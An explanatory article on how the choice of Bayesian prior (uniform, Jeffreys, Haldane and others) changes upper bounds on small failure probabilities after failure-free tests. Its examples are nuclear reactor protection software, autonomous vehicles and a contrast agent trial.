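# Uniform, Jeffreys and conservative priors: how the choice of prior changes Bayesian bounds on small failure probabilities

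## What does a bound on a small failure probability say, and why does it need a prior?

A bound on a failure probability is an upper limit on how often a system fails, together with a degree of confidence that the limit holds. Regulators and engineers use such bounds to decide whether equipment is safe enough to operate. A Bayesian bound is calculated from a record of trials and a prior distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability, chosen before the trials begin. The choice of prior makes little difference when the record contains many failures, but it can change the bound several-fold when there are few or none, as is usual for equipment built to be very safe.

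Analysts choose the prior in different ways. Some use a default prior, which is set by a rule rather than by knowledge of the system. Two common defaults are the uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Others state only what they can defend about the system, then use the least favourable prior consistent with those statements. This is called conservative Bayesian inference. All of these approaches use the same model of testing and the same rule for learning from the results.

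### Trials with a constant chance of failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a typical case, in which a utility wanted to show that the software-based protection system of a nuclear reactor fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. A demand is a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, in which the system must shut the reactor down safely. The utility owned a simulator that could generate demands like those of real operation, and the plan was to run 5,000 of them without a failure.

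The model behind such a test has one unknown, q, the probability that the system fails on a single demand. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. For a vehicle, a trial might be a mile of driving. The model assumes that q is the same on every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of passing one trial is then 1 − q, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − q)^n. The chance of k failures in n trials is proportional to q^k (1 − q)^(n−k).

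A system with q = 0.001 has a 0.7% chance of passing all 5,000 demands, and a system with q = 0.0001 has a 61% chance. The formula, viewed as a function of q with the test result held fixed, is the likelihood. It measures how well each value of q accounts for the result, and it is all that the test contributes to a Bayesian calculation.

Independence is a fair assumption for the reactor, because demands on its protection system come far apart and Littlewood and Wright think it reasonable that a restart clears any memory of the previous one. The assumption is weaker elsewhere. For example, Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions can lead an autonomous vehicle into a run of consecutive mistakes. A constant q is also doubtful when developers keep changing the product, as they do when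 road testing autonomous vehicles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, still use the constant-q model for such vehicles as a first approximation. With the model fixed, any difference between two Bayesian bounds on the same record comes from the prior.

### Classical and Bayesian confidence

A classical confidence bound needs no prior. After n trials without failure, the 99% upper bound is the failure probability b at which a system would have only a 1% chance of running that long without failing, so (1 − b)^n = 0.01. For b = 0.001 this gives n = 4,603 trials, which is why a plan for 5,000 demands gave the utility slightly more than 99% confidence. The 99% describes the test, which a system with q above 0.001 would have at most a 1% chance of passing.

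Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 systems, each with q just above 0.001. About ten will pass the 4,603 demands by luck. The regulator can correctly attach 99% classical confidence to each of those ten, although none of them meets the target. The procedure worked correctly, rejecting about 990 of the 1,000 bad systems. But the regulator cannot convert that rejection rate into a probability that a particular system that passed is good. That requires a prior, which here means knowledge of how common good systems were among those submitted.

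The Bayesian bound includes a prior, so it means that, given the prior and the test, the probability that q is at most b is c. Littlewood and Wright consider this the more natural reading of a bound. They also found that the same requirement takes 4,602 trials with the uniform prior, one fewer than in the classical calculation. Reading a classical bound as a probability about the system is sound only for someone whose prior was uniform or close to it, though the small difference between the two results makes that reading easy to adopt.

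A 95% Bayesian upper bound on a failure probability leaves a 5% probability that the true value is higher. D'Agostini, in *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples*, considers a physicist who has run 50 trials without seeing the event of interest. The uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 0.057, and the remaining 5% may be far too much for a process that the physicist expects to be very rare. D'Agostini suggests calculating the 50% bound as a check, which here is 0.013. A physicist who would not offer even odds that the event's probability exceeds 0.013 should not accept the 95% bound either, because both follow from the same posterior.

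Avoiding a prior does not always make the answer depend less on the analyst's choices. Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, note that non-Bayesian methods of constructing an interval can disagree substantially when the data contain little information. In one of their examples, missile rocket motors had three failures in 1,940 launches. The Navy wanted to know what fraction would fail by 20 years of age, and a standard classical method gave an interval from 0.023 to 0.9999.

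### Updating a prior with test results

Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution by multiplying the prior density at each value of q by the likelihood there, then rescaling so that the total probability is 1. The arithmetic is simplest with a Beta(α, β) prior, whose density is proportional to q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers that the analyst chooses. Multiplying by q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) only adds to the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k).

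Each failure therefore adds one to α and each success adds one to β, so the prior can be read as a record of imaginary earlier trials, with α failures and β successes. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), corresponds to one failure and one success. The counts need not be whole numbers, and the Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). The larger the sum α + β, the more real evidence it takes to move the prior. A Beta(1, 999) prior counts as a thousand trials, and ten more will barely shift it. The prior mean is α/(α + β), and the posterior mean after k failures in n trials is (α + k)/(α + β + n).

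### Three claims from one posterior

A posterior distribution can support several claims about a system, and a reader has to know which one an analyst is making. The bound is the claim that the failure probability q is at most b, with confidence c. The posterior mean of q is the probability that the next trial fails. The probability of surviving the next m trials is the posterior mean of (1 − q)^m, which for m = 1 is one minus the posterior mean of q.

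Littlewood and Wright object to safety requirements that consist only of a bound. An assessor who is 99% sure that q is at most 0.001 assigns 1% probability to values between 0.001 and 1, but the bound does not specify where in that range the 1% lies. If it lies just above 0.001, the chance that the system fails on the next demand can be as low as about 0.00001. If it lies at 1, where the system always fails, the chance is at least 0.01, ten times the bound.

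In Littlewood and Wright's own test, 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence, under a uniform prior, that q is below 0.001. The same posterior gives a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, but only an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright also reject putting a single estimate of q into (1 − q)^m. With no failures, the usual estimate, k/n, is zero, so this method gives a zero probability of failure over any number of future demands.

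### Why the prior matters most when nothing has failed

According to D'Agostini, a Beta(α, β) prior stops mattering when the observed failures far outnumber α and the observed successes far outnumber β. After 50 failures in 10,000 trials, the posterior mean is 0.0051 under the uniform prior and 0.0050 under a Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior, which strongly favours small values. After no failures in 10,000 trials, the two means are 0.0001 and 0.00001. A longer test without failures would lower both means but barely change their tenfold ratio, because the posterior mean after n trials without a failure is α/(α + β + n).

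For ten trials without failure, the likelihood is (1 − q)^10, where q is the failure probability. It is 0.03 at q = 0.3, 0.35 at q = 0.1, 0.90 at q = 0.01 and 0.99 at q = 0.001. Ten trials without failure are therefore strong evidence that a system does not fail one time in three. They hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a hundred trials from one that fails once in a million, since both would very probably have passed. For any large number n of trials without failure, the likelihood is about 0.05 at q = 3/n and about 0.90 at q = 0.1/n. Well below 1/n it is practically flat, so the posterior there has nearly the same shape as the prior.

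The table shows how the same ten trials without a failure update two priors. One is uniform, and the other is uniform in the logarithm of q, so it gives equal probability to each factor of ten, here from one in a million up to 1. D'Agostini offers the second as an option for rare processes.

| Range of q | Uniform, before | Uniform, after | Log-uniform, before | Log-uniform, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
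| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 31% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 9% | 58% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.9% | 9.4% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.09% | 1.0% | 17% | 21% |
| below 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 33% | 42% |

Under both priors, the test moves a great deal of probability out of the top row but barely changes the relative probabilities of the lower rows. Under the uniform prior, the range from 0.001 to 0.01 was ten times as probable as the range below it before the test, and is about nine and a half times as probable after it. Under the log-uniform prior, the two ranges were equally probable and remain nearly so.

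Both analysts saw the same ten successes and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their different priors change all three claims. The 95% bound on q is 0.24 under the uniform prior and 0.048 under the log-uniform one. The chance that the eleventh trial fails is 8.3% under the uniform prior and 0.8% under the log-uniform one, and the chance of passing ten more trials is 52% and 94%, respectively.

A prior can have a plausible mean and still perform badly. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) treats events whose true probability is about 1/n or smaller, and considers a Beta(0.01, 9.99) prior for an event that the analyst expects about once in a thousand trials. The prior's mean is 0.001, but about 90% of its probability lies below one in a million, because the parameter 0.01 acts as a hundredth of an imaginary failure, which is very weak evidence that failures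 happen at all. The paper found that priors chosen by their mean perform very poorly over a wide range of small true values, even when the mean equals the true value.

A prior can also put too little weight on small failure probabilities. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) constructs one whose density shrinks exponentially fast as q approaches zero. An observer who starts from this prior needs an enormous amount of data to accept that a rare event is rare, and however much data they have, it would be insufficient for some small enough true value of q.

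Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, measured testing in hours of running time instead of separate trials. They showed that an observer who starts from a particular "ignorance" prior and then sees a program run without failure for any length of time should give it only even odds of running as long again. With that prior, reaching even odds of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion failure-free hours of testing. They also looked for priors that would give even odds of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of failure-free testing. One such prior gave the program a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours without failure before the test began, and the test raised that chance to 50%.

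## What bounds do the uniform and the Jeffreys prior give when nothing has failed?

Both priors are Beta distributions, so their posteriors are too. After n trials without a failure, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), becomes Beta(1/2, n + 1/2). Using the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform is equivalent to starting with half a success and half a failure less. In a long test the half success hardly matters, but having half a failure less lowers the 95% upper bound by more than a third.

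### The uniform prior and the rule of three

A uniform prior has the same density at every value of q, so after n passes the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood, (1 − q)^n. The area under that curve between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), and dividing by it gives a posterior density of (n + 1)(1 − q)^n. The probability that q exceeds b is the area to the right of b, which is (1 − b)^(n+1). An analyst who wants confidence c sets this equal to 1 − c and solves for b:

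b = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/(n+1))

With n = 50 and c = 0.95 the formula gives 0.057, the bound in D'Agostini's example of the physicist.

The classical bound solves (1 − b)^n = 1 − c instead. The exponent is n rather than n + 1, so the uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra passed trial. This is because the uniform prior gives probability 1 − b to values above b, which is also the chance that a system with failure probability b passes a single trial. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference stays at one trial however many failures the test produces.

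When b is small, ln(1 − b) is nearly −b, and the formula reduces to b ≈ −ln(1 − c)/(n + 1). The value of −ln(1 − c) is 3.00 at 95% confidence and 4.61 at 99%, so the bounds are about 3/n and 4.6/n. Statisticians call the first bound the rule of three. For ten trials without a failure, the rule gives 0.30, while the classical bound is 0.26 and the uniform-prior bound is 0.24. For 100 trials, all three round to 0.03.

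The rule also gives the length of a test, since a claim that q is at most b needs about 3/b trials. Zhao and colleagues apply several methods to a question from an earlier RAND Corporation study, which asked how far autonomous vehicles must drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, the number of fatality-free miles that the RAND study requires for 95% confidence that the vehicles are as safe as human drivers. The uniform prior requires one mile fewer for the same confidence.

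### The protection software at Sizewell B

Bounds of this kind played a part in the history of Sizewell B, a UK nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the reactor's software-based protection system was originally required to have a failure probability no worse than 0.0001 per demand, but that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence, which included the quality of the production process and analysis of the finished code, was strong enough for that figure.

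A review of the whole plant then considered a second, simpler protection system built from hardware. It showed that the plant would be safe enough if the software achieved a failure probability of 0.001. The regulators accepted this revised figure on qualitative evidence. Bishop and colleagues report that statistical testing, done after the reactor was licensed, supported the claim of 0.001 at a high confidence level.

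The worked example from here on is a run of 4,602 demands without a failure. Under a uniform prior, this is the shortest such run that gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 0.001. The number comes from the formula, not from the test log of the unnamed reactor that Littlewood and Wright describe. That reactor closely matches Sizewell B.

Littlewood and Wright also explain that the engineers produced each demand by choosing a type of event, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, according to its probability in real operation, and then drawing details such as the size and location of the break from a further distribution. The 99% confidence depends on these distributions matching real operation and on the testers recognising every failure. Bishop and colleagues point out that an assessor will rarely be certain of such assumptions, and that any doubt reduces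 the confidence further. The calculations that follow assume that both are true.

### Where the Jeffreys prior comes from

A prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Littlewood and Wright give the example of software that runs continuously, whose reliability can be stated as a failure rate λ per hour or as the probability q = 1 − e^(−λ) of failing within one hour. A uniform prior on λ gives q a prior density proportional to 1/(1 − q), which puts more weight on unreliable systems.

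This change of scale affects the bound very little. A uniform prior on λ gives exactly the classical bound, which removes the one-trial difference. Other scales can have a much larger effect. For example, after ten trials without a failure, the log-uniform prior of the previous section gave a 95% bound only a fifth as high as the uniform prior's.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that removes this dependence on scale. Kass and Wasserman, in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, call it Jeffreys's general rule. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well one trial can be expected to distinguish a value of q from nearby values.

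For a pass-or-fail trial the calculation is short. The log-likelihood is ln q if the trial fails and ln(1 − q) if it passes. The slopes of these two functions are 1/q and −1/(1 − q). The Fisher information is the average of the squared slopes, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes:

q × 1/q² + (1 − q) × 1/(1 − q)² = 1/q + 1/(1 − q) = 1/(q(1 − q))

The square root is 1/√(q(1 − q)), or q^(−1/2) (1 − q)^(−1/2). This is the density of Beta(1/2, 1/2), apart from a constant that makes the total probability 1.

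The same expression appears in the standard deviation of the observed fraction of failures, which is √(q(1 − q)/n) over n trials. For 10,000 trials this is 0.005 when q is 0.5 and 0.0003 when q is 0.001, so a test of fixed length can distinguish much closer values of q near zero than near a half. The Jeffreys density is high where the test can distinguish closer values.

The rule gives the same prior on the λ scale. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to λ is its slope with respect to q multiplied by dq/dλ, which equals 1 − q. The Fisher information is therefore multiplied by (1 − q)² and becomes (1 − q)/q, so the rule gives a prior density for λ of √((1 − q)/q). Converting the Jeffreys prior for q to the λ scale gives the same density, because conversion multiplies 1/√(q(1 − q)) by dq/dλ, and (1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q).

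The agreement holds for any change of scale. Changing the scale multiplies a density by some factor and the Fisher information by the square of that factor. Jeffreys's rule takes the square root of the Fisher information, so the prior changes by the same factor as a density. Two analysts who follow the rule on different scales will therefore report the same bound. This consistency does not mean that the prior is neutral about the system.

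Jeffreys favoured this prior less strongly than its name suggests. According to Kass and Wasserman, his earlier rule gave a quantity confined to a bounded interval a constant density, which for a failure probability is the uniform prior. He also used the uniform prior when testing a hypothesis about a probability. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys’ Theory of Probability revisited*, find that his book gives little argument for preferring the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior to the uniform, and they quote his remark that "we may as well use the uniform distribution".

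### The Jeffreys bound after a clean test

After n trials without a failure the Jeffreys posterior density is proportional to q^(−1/2) (1 − q)^(n−1/2). No simple formula gives its bounds exactly, though any statistical package will compute them. For a long test there is a good approximation. When q is small, the density is close to q^(−1/2) e^(−nq), and replacing q with z = √(2nq) turns this into e^(−z²/2), the right-hand half of the bell curve. A normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean with probability 95%, and within 2.58 with probability 99%. Since nq = z²/2, the bounds are:

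- 1.92/n at 95% confidence
- 3.32/n at 99% confidence

The posterior mean is (1/2)/(n + 1), half the value that the uniform prior gives.

The table applies both priors to 4,602 demands without a failure.

| After 4,602 demands without a failure | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 95% bound on q | 0.00065 | 0.00042 |
| 99% bound on q | 0.00100 | 0.00072 |
| Posterior mean of q | 0.00022 | 0.00011 |
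| Confidence that q is at most 0.001 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Confidence that q is at most 0.0001 | 37% | 66% |
| Chance of passing the next 1,000 demands | 82% | 91% |

Under the Jeffreys prior, 3,316 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that q is at most 0.001, which is 1,286 fewer than under the uniform prior. For the original Sizewell B requirement of 0.0001, about 33,000 demands are needed under the Jeffreys prior and about 46,000 under the uniform prior.

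The fifth row of the table shows a larger disagreement, over the figure of 0.0001 that the experts could not agree on before testing. After the same 4,602 clean demands, an analyst with a uniform prior would still think the software's failure probability more likely than not to be above 0.0001, while an analyst with a Jeffreys prior would give odds of about two to one that it is below.

In a long test without a failure, each bound is approximately a constant divided by n, so more testing barely changes the ratio between them. The Jeffreys bound is about 64% of the uniform one at 95% confidence and about 72% at 99%. The priors also give different chances of a second failure-free run as long as the first, about 50% under the uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior.

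### Why the Jeffreys bound is lower

The Jeffreys prior puts far more probability near zero than the uniform prior does. Before any testing, the uniform prior assigns a probability of 0.1% to failure probabilities below 0.001, and the Jeffreys prior assigns 2.0%, twenty times as much. The ratio grows as the threshold falls, with 0.01% and 0.64% below 0.0001, and 0.0001% and 0.064% below one in a million. For small x, the Jeffreys prior's probability below x is about 0.64√x, so dividing x by 100 divides this probability by only about 10, while the uniform prior's probability is divided by 100.

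The Jeffreys prior is symmetrical, so it also puts 2.0% of its probability above 0.999. That part does not affect the bound, because a system that nearly always fails would not pass 4,602 demands. The bound depends on how each prior divides its probability among the small values.

Of the probability that each prior places below 0.001, the share below 0.0001 is 10% for the uniform prior and 32% for the Jeffreys prior. A test with no failures barely changes the relative probabilities of such small values, so the Jeffreys posterior keeps most of this extra weight on the smallest values, which lowers the bound.

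The choice of prior matters most for claims at modest confidence. After 4,602 demands, the 50% bound is 0.00015 under the uniform prior and 0.00005 under the Jeffreys prior, a factor of three. The ratio of the Jeffreys density to the uniform density is proportional to 1/√q, which falls steeply near zero and slowly further out. High-confidence bounds depend on the upper end of the posterior, where the two densities have more similar shapes.

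### How often the Jeffreys bound is right

A default prior isn't meant to describe the particular system being tested, so one reasonable way to judge it is by how its bounds would perform over many tests. Tian and colleagues note that much of the work on default priors aims at good coverage, meaning that the stated percentage of bounds or intervals contain the true value. Classical statisticians judge their own methods by the same standard.

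Suppose a system's failure probability q is just above the Jeffreys 95% bound for n trials without a failure, so that nq is slightly more than 1.92. The system passes all n trials with probability (1 − q)^n, which is about e^(−1.92), or 14.7%, and the 95% bound is then below q. If the system fails even once, the bound is above q. The bound is therefore wrong for this system about 14.7% of the time, nearly three times the nominal 5%. The same calculation for the 99% bound gives an error rate of 3.6%, compared with the nominal 1%.

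Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 systems, each with q = 0.00042, and a regulator tests each on 4,602 demands. About 145 will pass without a failure. If the regulator uses the Jeffreys prior, they will state with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.000417 for each of those 145 systems, and will be wrong about all of them. The worst case for the classical bound is a batch with q just above 0.00065, where about 50 systems would pass and the bound would be wrong for those 50. In a long test, the uniform prior has almost the same worst-case error rate as the classical method. After only ten trials, its rate is slightly higher, at 6.6%.

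The shortfall affects a limited range of systems. If the true q is below 1.92/n, the Jeffreys bound is always correct, because a test with no failures gives the smallest possible bound. Coverage drops to 85% just above that point, then climbs as tests with no failures become rarer, reaching 95% again at about 3/n. Shallower dips follow at higher values. The systems at risk of a wrong claim are therefore those slightly worse than the bound, which a safety test ought to catch.

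Published comparisons agree with this arithmetic. In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott calculated the coverage of ten kinds of one-sided 95% bound for samples of 30, at 999 values of the true proportion. The coverage of the Jeffreys bound dropped sharply at some proportions near 0 and near 1. For 30 trials, the Jeffreys upper bound has its lowest coverage just above q = 0.06, where it is again 85%. Coverage of the exact classical (Clopper–Pearson) bound never fell below 95%, though it was often higher than necessary. Liu and Kott rate the Jeffreys method as good for proportions between 0.2 and 0.8, but prefer others outside that range. Even the coverage of their own bound dipped to 90.1%.

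A method can do well for two-sided intervals and badly for one-sided bounds, because a two-sided interval can miss too often on one side and too rarely on the other, and the two errors partly cancel in the total error rate. A claim that a failure probability is at most b can be wrong in only one direction, so no such cancellation occurs.

In defence of the Jeffreys bound, 85% is its worst case, and it does better at other values of q. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the same choice between worst-case and average coverage for classical methods. An exact interval has at least the stated coverage for every value of the proportion, but it is longer than an approximate interval or needs a larger sample. An approximate interval has the stated coverage only on average and may fall below it for some values.

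The Jeffreys bound does have an average guarantee, since exactly 95% of the 95% bounds would be correct if someone drew systems at random from the Jeffreys prior and tested each one. But half of those systems would fail on more than half of their demands, and no manufacturer of protection systems submits anything like that, so the guarantee gives a regulator little reassurance about real submissions. The uniform prior's average guarantee rests on an equally unrealistic assumption, but a regulator does not have to rely on it, because the uniform bound stays close to the classical bound for every value of q.

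### Who recommends the Jeffreys prior

Zhao and colleagues include the Jeffreys prior in their comparison because regulatory guidance suggests it. They cite the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003). Contractors, most of them at the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, wrote the handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It is technical advice and does not have the force of a regulation.

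Probabilistic risk assessment calculates how likely accidents are in a plant from the failure probabilities of its parts. Many of those parts have never failed, so the simplest estimate, k/n for k failures in n demands, is zero. Kelly and Smith (2011), in *Bayesian Inference for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, list this among the reasons for using Bayesian methods. They also describe a risk-assessment procedure that estimated a failure probability as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). This is the posterior mean under the noninformative Jeffreys prior, and for 4,602 demands without a failure it gives 0.00011.

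The posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior, (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), is conservative on average. Over many repeated tests of the same system, it averages (nq + 0.5)/(n + 1), which is higher than q whenever q is below a half. A risk model that uses this formula for hundreds of components will, on average, slightly overstate how often each one fails.

When used for an upper bound on a single system's failure probability, however, the Jeffreys prior can err in the unsafe direction, giving a bound that is too low. After a test with no failures, the 95% Jeffreys bound equals the 85% classical bound. Matching the 95% classical bound of about 3/n would take a 98.6% Jeffreys bound.

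## Is any default prior neutral when nothing has failed?

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both have the form Beta(a, a), where a is both the number of imaginary failures and the number of imaginary successes. Statisticians have proposed several values of a between 0 and 1 as defaults, and most of them describe their choice as a way to let the data determine the result.

### A contrast agent with no reactions

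The main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) comes from medicine. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent to make parts of the body show up on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. Here q is the probability that a patient given the new agent has this reaction.

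The rule of three gives a 95% bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. The report is weak evidence in either direction, because an agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time.

Winkler and colleagues calculated the 95% bound for every Beta(a, a) prior with a between 0 and 1. For the 167 patients, the bound is 0.018 under the uniform prior (a = 1) and approaches zero as a shrinks. The range is wider with fewer patients, and for 20 patients it runs from near zero to 0.133. The table shows five cases for the 167 patients.

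| Prior | 95% bound on q | Chance that the next patient reacts | Probability that the new agent is safer than the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1.77% | 0.59% | 22% |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys | 1.14% | 0.30% | 52% |
| Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.88% | 0.20% | 66% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.35% | 0.06% | 90% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.002% | 0.006% | 99% |

A hospital deciding whether to switch agents could therefore get almost any answer from the same 167 patients. In the last row, the chance that the next patient reacts is higher than the 95% bound. This chance is the posterior mean. Nearly all of the posterior lies at very small values of q, but the few percent above the bound lie at values large enough to raise the mean past it.

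The fall occurs because the priors put more probability close to 0 and close to 1 as a decreases. A clean record removes the probability near 1 and leaves the probability near 0. Before the report arrived, the Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior already gave a 47% chance that none of 167 patients would react, and a 47% chance that all of them would. The uniform prior gave each of those outcomes a 0.6% chance.

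Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis whose result depends this much on the choice of default prior cannot count as objective. They also conclude that nobody who knows anything about contrast agents would hold any of these priors, because a symmetric prior places half its probability on values of q above 0.5, where the agent would harm most of the people who receive it.

The half of the prior above 0.5 has almost no direct effect on the bound, but the objection still has force because it shows that the prior doesn't represent anyone's opinion, so neither does the posterior. The low probability that the prior gives to very small failure rates does affect the bound. Before any patient received the new agent, the uniform prior gave it a 0.15% chance of being safer than the old one, and the Jeffreys prior gave it 2.5%. A radiologist would probably have put the chance closer to even.

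### Why Beta(0, 0) gives no bound

The limit of the family, Beta(0, 0), is called the Haldane prior, after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Agresti (2006), in *Bayesian Inference for Categorical Data Analysis*, reports Haldane's 1948 reasoning that someone estimating a mutation rate might guess it is about as likely to lie between one in 100,000 and one in a million as between one in a million and one in ten million. That is a natural way to think about rare events, and it makes the prior density proportional to 1/q for small q. The prior is also attractive because, as Kerman (2011) points out in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, it is the only member of the family whose posterior mean equals the observed fraction k/n.

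The Haldane prior, proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), gives no valid posterior when no failures have been observed. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior density would be proportional to (1 − q)^166 / q. Turning this into a probability distribution requires dividing by the area under the curve, but that area is infinite. Near zero the curve is almost exactly 1/q, and the area under 1/q is about 2.3 for every factor of ten in q, with infinitely many factors of ten between any positive number and zero. A single reaction among the patients would multiply the density by q, which would cancel the 1/q and make the area finite.

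An analyst can make Haldane's idea work by setting a smallest possible value of q, which gives the log-uniform prior that D'Agostini offers for rare processes. The bound then depends on that value. For the contrast agent, the 95% bound is 0.39% if the smallest value is one in a million and 0.14% if it is one in a trillion. No feasible number of patients could show which value is right.

### Uniform on which scale?

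The Haldane prior is uniform too, but in the log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), rather than in q. This dependence on scale is an old objection to treating uniformity as ignorance. The assumption that an unknown probability has a uniform prior is called Bayes' postulate. According to the textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Thomas Bayes seems to have had doubts about it, which were part of the reason he did not publish his paper. R. A. Fisher, the postulate's most persistent critic, used a colleague's supposed proof of it in *Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) as an example of the poor state of the subject. Agresti cites a 1956 book in which Fisher objected that uniform priors on other scales lead to different results.

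Suppose a doctor thinks of the contrast agent's risk as "one patient in N" and treats every N from 1 to 1,000,000 as equally likely. Because 99.9% of those values are above 1,000, the doctor starts out 99.9% sure that the risk is below one in a thousand, even though this prior sounds as noncommittal as a uniform prior on q. After the 167 patients, the doctor's 95% bound is about one in 51,000, or 0.002%. The colleague with a uniform prior on q has a bound of 1.77%, roughly 900 times higher.

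The same reasoning applies to the whole family. A prior uniform in the square root of q has a density proportional to q^(−1/2), which matches the Jeffreys prior near zero. Near zero, a prior uniform in the cube root of q matches Beta(1/3, 1/3), and one uniform in the logarithm of q matches Haldane's. After a test without failures, only small values of q remain plausible, so people who disagree about a are disagreeing about which function of q should be uniform, and the data have no bearing on that choice.

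Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior on every scale, but it uses the Fisher information, which depends on the plan of the test. If the plan fixes the number of patients, the rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2). If a hospital instead plans to continue until the first reaction, the expected number of patients is 1/q. The Fisher information is then 1/q times as large as for one patient, or 1/(q²(1 − q)), and the prior density is proportional to 1/(q√(1 − q)), which behaves like Haldane's prior near zero. If two hospitals with these different plans had each treated 167 patients without a reaction, the rule would give a bound of 1.14% for the hospital that planned a fixed number of patients and no bound for the other.

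### The case for each default

Defenders of the uniform prior have concentrated on the case of zero failures. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen used it as their test case in *A Comparison of BayesLaplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). According to Kerman, they argued that priors with a parameter below 1, especially one close to 0, add too much information of their own to the posterior. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same three statisticians showed that, of the common default priors, only the uniform and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three, and they recommended the uniform. Tuyl extended the defence to trials with more than two possible outcomes in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017).

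A regulator can reasonably prefer the uniform prior because it agrees with the rule of three, but that agreement isn't a good reason to call it neutral. Kerman notes that the uniform prior's bound is the highest in the family only because the family stops at a = 1. Its bound is cautious because of the weight the prior puts on middling values of q. A Beta(2, 2) prior puts more weight there and would raise the contrast agent's bound to about 2.8%. Even after one failure in a long test, the uniform prior puts 74% of the posterior probability above the observed failure rate.

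The Jeffreys prior has another justification besides its independence of scale. For a single failure probability, it is also the reference prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which is the prior to which the data are expected to add the most information. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, looked for a single prior of this kind to serve many quantities at once. Tuyl replied that their proposal for several outcomes is inadequate when some of the outcomes have not occurred. Agresti also cites work by Brown, Cai and DasGupta that supports the Jeffreys prior for confidence intervals, but those intervals are two-sided, so the work does not answer the objection that Jeffreys upper bounds are too often too low.

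Kerman proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3) as a compromise and calls it neutral because the posterior gives about equal probability to values above and below the observed failure rate. For one failure in 40 trials, the probability that q exceeds 1/40 is 51% under this prior, compared with 57% under the Jeffreys prior, 73% under the uniform prior and 37% under Haldane's. This holds for any test length, provided there has been at least one failure and at least one success.

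With no failures, the observed rate is zero and no value of q lies below it, so the definition of neutrality cannot be applied. Kerman acknowledges this and writes that the posterior percentiles are then essentially arbitrary unless the analyst regards the prior as informative. The prior still gives a 95% bound of about 1.5/n, which Kerman calls a rule of three halves. This bound does worse than the Jeffreys bound under repeated testing. A system whose failure probability is just above 1.47/n passes all n trials 23% of the time, and each time the bound is too low. Kerman's answer is that an authority overseeing many clinical trials should care more about average performance than about the worst case.

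Kerman also defends the symmetry that Winkler and colleagues criticize, because a default has to work for successes as well as failures, and an asymmetric one would give conflicting results if someone swapped the labels. The symmetric default represents having no idea how large q is. Kerman agrees that it is no longer the best choice once an analyst knows that the rate should be about one in a thousand. The two sides therefore have little to disagree about in the contrast agent example, because everyone involved knew the old agent's record.

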